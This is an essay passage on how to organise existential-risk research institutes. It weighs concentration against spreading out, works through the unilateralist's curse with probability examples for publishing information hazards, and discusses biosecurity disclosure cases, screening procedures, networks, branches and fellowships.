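### Whether to concentrate people and money

The main argument for a few large institutes is that researchers learn from one another. Bostrom's researchers worked out ideas together in a seminar room whose whiteboards Sandberg calls "the shared brains" of the institute. A group of 12 contains 66 possible pairs of people, while three groups of four contain only 18 in total, so dividing the researchers removes nearly three-quarters of the pairs who might talk over lunch. Researchers at different institutes can still talk online, but they are less likely to discover by accident that they are working on the same problem.

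Small institutes also spend a larger share of their money on administration. The unbuilt Canberra centre would have had three administrators among its nine staff, so four such centres would have 12 among 36. If a single institute of 36 people needed only eight administrators, it could hire four more researchers for a similar sum.

A founder also has to find suitable people. Delegations of civil servants visited Bostrom's institute to learn how to set up successful research institutions at home, but a colleague whom Sandberg quotes thought nobody could copy it without the right people and culture. If a new institute hired four researchers from Cambridge's small team, it might weaken the centre it was meant to back up.

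These advantages shrink as an institute grows. A group of 40 has 780 possible pairs, and nobody can keep up with that many conversations. Bostrom's institute, with about 40 staff, had outgrown its informal habits and could not spend all its money.

A second institute can also hire people whom the first cannot. Sandberg reports that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior researchers whose discipline belonged to a different faculty. The preference for candidates from elite universities sometimes blocked people from under-represented groups. An institute in an engineering faculty, or in a country with different hiring rules, could employ some of these people. This would increase the number of researchers in the field instead of dividing the existing ones among more institutes.

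Donors could get most of the benefit of both approaches by waiting until four or five researchers in a new place were working well together, and then giving them secure posts. An institute founded before its researchers are recruited may end up with administrators and no shared culture. Sandberg's view that long-term money is worth more than a large sum supports waiting, but he is drawing on one institute.

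### The unilateralist's curse

More institutes also mean more people who could release an information hazard, which is true information whose spread can cause harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this can be dangerous even if everyone means well. If any member of a group can act alone, the member with the most optimistic view of the action decides for all of them. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but only one had to think it was safe. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few "could do little harm", released them in 1859, and they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

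Suppose several institutes hold the same harmful result, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance rises from 14 per cent with three institutes to 26 per cent with six and 46 per cent with twelve, even though none of them has become more careless.

Bostrom and colleagues use a more general model, in which each agent's estimate of an action's value is the true value *V* plus a random error. *F* gives the probability that an error is below a certain size, and *N* is the number of agents:

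chance that at least one acts = 1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent will go ahead about 16 per cent of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent. The errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the pessimists cannot stop an optimist from going ahead.

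Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. One is for the agents to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although sharing evidence about an information hazard may itself cause harm. Another is for each agent to become more cautious as the group grows. In one version of the model, each agent should act only if it estimates the value to be above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four.

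The agents can also keep their own opinions but let the group decide. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety, and they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. Scientific journals later began screening papers that might help people make biological weapons. National laws are less reliable protection if the new institutes are in many countries, because researchers may be free to publish in whichever country takes the most favourable view of the risk.

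A majority vote makes mistaken publication much less likely. If three institutes each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring publication, the chance that at least two are wrong is 0.7 per cent, compared with a 14 per cent chance of a mistake when each can publish alone. Giving every institute a veto would block too many useful papers. If each of twelve institutes had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a useful paper, at least one would block it 46 per cent of the time.

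### What careful researchers would do

*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that the unilateralist's curse is much weaker if people allow for it. A researcher who thinks a paper is safe should ask why nobody else has published it. If the others have all looked at the evidence and kept quiet, they probably think the paper is harmful. But if everyone stays silent for this reason, nobody can learn anything about the paper from their silence. In the stable solution, researchers who think the paper is safe publish it only some of the time.

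The post's example has 15 researchers, each right 75 per cent of the time about a paper that is equally likely to be useful or harmful. They consider the two kinds of mistake equally bad. In the stable solution, each researcher who thinks the paper is safe publishes it about 15 per cent of the time. The results are:

| How they decide | Harmful paper published | Useful paper never published |
|---|---|---|
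| Each follows their own first impression | 99% | Almost 0% |
| Each allows for the others' silence | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Allowing for the curse more than halves the danger but keeps some useful papers from appearing. A vote is better on both counts, unless withholding a useful paper does almost no harm. The post cites evidence that people in jury experiments and companies in auctions make some of these allowances. But companies that bid repeatedly can learn from overpaying, whereas an institute may face a truly dangerous result only once.

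### How large the danger is

The figure of 46 per cent applies only if twelve institutes all hold the same harmful result, and most institutes never will. An institute that studies volcanoes or citizens' assemblies adds almost nothing to the danger, so founders should count only those that work on subjects such as pathogens or weapons. Even there, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, expect most research proposals to pass a security check quickly.

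Institutions often catch mistakes as well. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects and can safely pass it on, because later trials exist to detect those effects. But Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Many existential-risk institutes study these.

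Institutes that look for ways civilisation might end may find dangers that others have missed, and even warning people about them can do harm. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own biological weapons programme. An institute that does no laboratory work could do similar harm by publishing a detailed list of the worst possible attacks.

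*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who defied the majority have often done great good, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the rule might have done harm in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most of those with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The post adds that the dangers of sharing weapons technology are already widely understood, so well-meaning individuals cause little of the harm.

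The mousepox dispute casts doubt on that last point. In 2001 Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice reported that a modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Some experts feared that publication would help someone make smallpox resistant to its vaccine. Others thought it was useful because it showed the need for drugs as well as vaccines. The danger was easy to see once the work was done, but Lewis and colleagues found that experts still disagreed about whether to publish.

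Secrecy can also do harm. In 2013 researchers who believed they had found a new botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no known antitoxin seemed to work. This limited how many groups could develop a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacteria, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins didn't work. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend thinking about possible misuse before an experiment starts, and releasing information in the way that helps defenders most and attackers least.

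Mistakes are also unlikely to be fully independent. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas noted in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that real agents will probably share some of their information. Suppose each of twelve institutes still has a 5 per cent chance of error, but three of the five percentage points come from a mistake they would all make together, such as trusting the same faulty vaccine study. The chance that at least one publishes then falls from 46 to about 24 per cent.

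This complicates the case for founding new institutes to bring in different thinking. The more independent the institutes are, the more likely it is that one will publish something the others consider dangerous. But independence also makes a vote among them more reliable, since voting cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares. A more varied field therefore needs to agree on how it will decide about dangerous results before one appears.

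Screening inside each institute would help in the meantime. Atanda and colleagues designed a procedure for the Meselson Center, which studies biological threats at RAND. Researchers complete a form that takes under 30 minutes with each proposal, and another that takes about an hour once the project is under way. They repeat both at the end, in case they have found something unexpected. Managers can bring in independent reviewers, who may recommend leaving out sensitive methods or, in rare cases, stopping the work. To use invented rates, if screening like this cut each institute's chance of publishing in error from 5 to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of twelve institutes did so would fall from 46 to 11 per cent. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that self-regulation can fail.

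A new institute with five staff may have no independent reviewer to ask. Several institutes could share a small panel of reviewers from different countries that decides by majority vote. Without these safeguards, the panel could give the oldest institutes control over what newer ones publish. Bostrom and colleagues similarly warned in 2013 that conformity can help groups that are already powerful.

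### Networks, branches and fellowships

Institutes can also work with people in more countries without founding new institutes there. Sundaram and Mani describe the Global Catastrophic Risk Science-Policy Interface, a network of researchers and policymakers that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk set up with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva. According to the Cambridge centre, members came from more than 30 organisations in Asia, Africa, Europe and the Americas. They formed an expert group in July 2021, held an online workshop that October, met monthly from January to May 2022 and held a workshop in Cambridge in October 2022.

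*Building a Science-Policy Interface* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023) sets out the lessons from the network, whose members commented on one another's grant proposals and policy work. *A Science Policy Interface for GCR*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, lists collaborations with the United Nations disaster-risk office, the Secretary-General's office and officials concerned with the Biological Weapons Convention. The centre claims that the network built trust and amplified views from the Global South, though it sensibly describes it as "one tool among many". These claims are the centre's own assessment, and it names no government decision that changed as a result.

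The Cambridge and Geneva organisations also worked with the United Nations disaster-risk office and the International Science Council to publish the briefing *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023). It explained how investment in infrastructure, armies and technology can create risks as well as opportunities. The seven people who produced it already had employers, so reaching an international body does not always require a new institute.

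A network is much cheaper than an institute because its members already have salaries and offices. It could also host the shared panel on dangerous results. But if one institute supplies the organisers, the network gives little protection against closure, because its meetings may stop when that institute loses its funding. A network that meets by monthly call also provides no jobs for young researchers.

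A branch at a foreign university can employ people and still use the parent institute's accountants, training and reputation. How well it protects the field against the parent's closure depends on who funds it. A branch funded entirely by the parent's grants will probably close with it, whereas one whose university pays for two or three permanent posts could continue alone. The partners should settle who will pay for posts at the start, when the university has the most reason to agree.

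Travelling fellowships are a better way to pass on an institute's culture. A researcher from Nairobi could spend a year in Cambridge, or a Cambridge researcher could spend a year in Nairobi and work with several people there. The most successful fellows may stay abroad, but a funder could reduce that risk by requiring the home university to promise a post before the fellowship begins. Once several fellows had returned to the same university, they would have the shared experience to start an institute and could judge whether they needed one.
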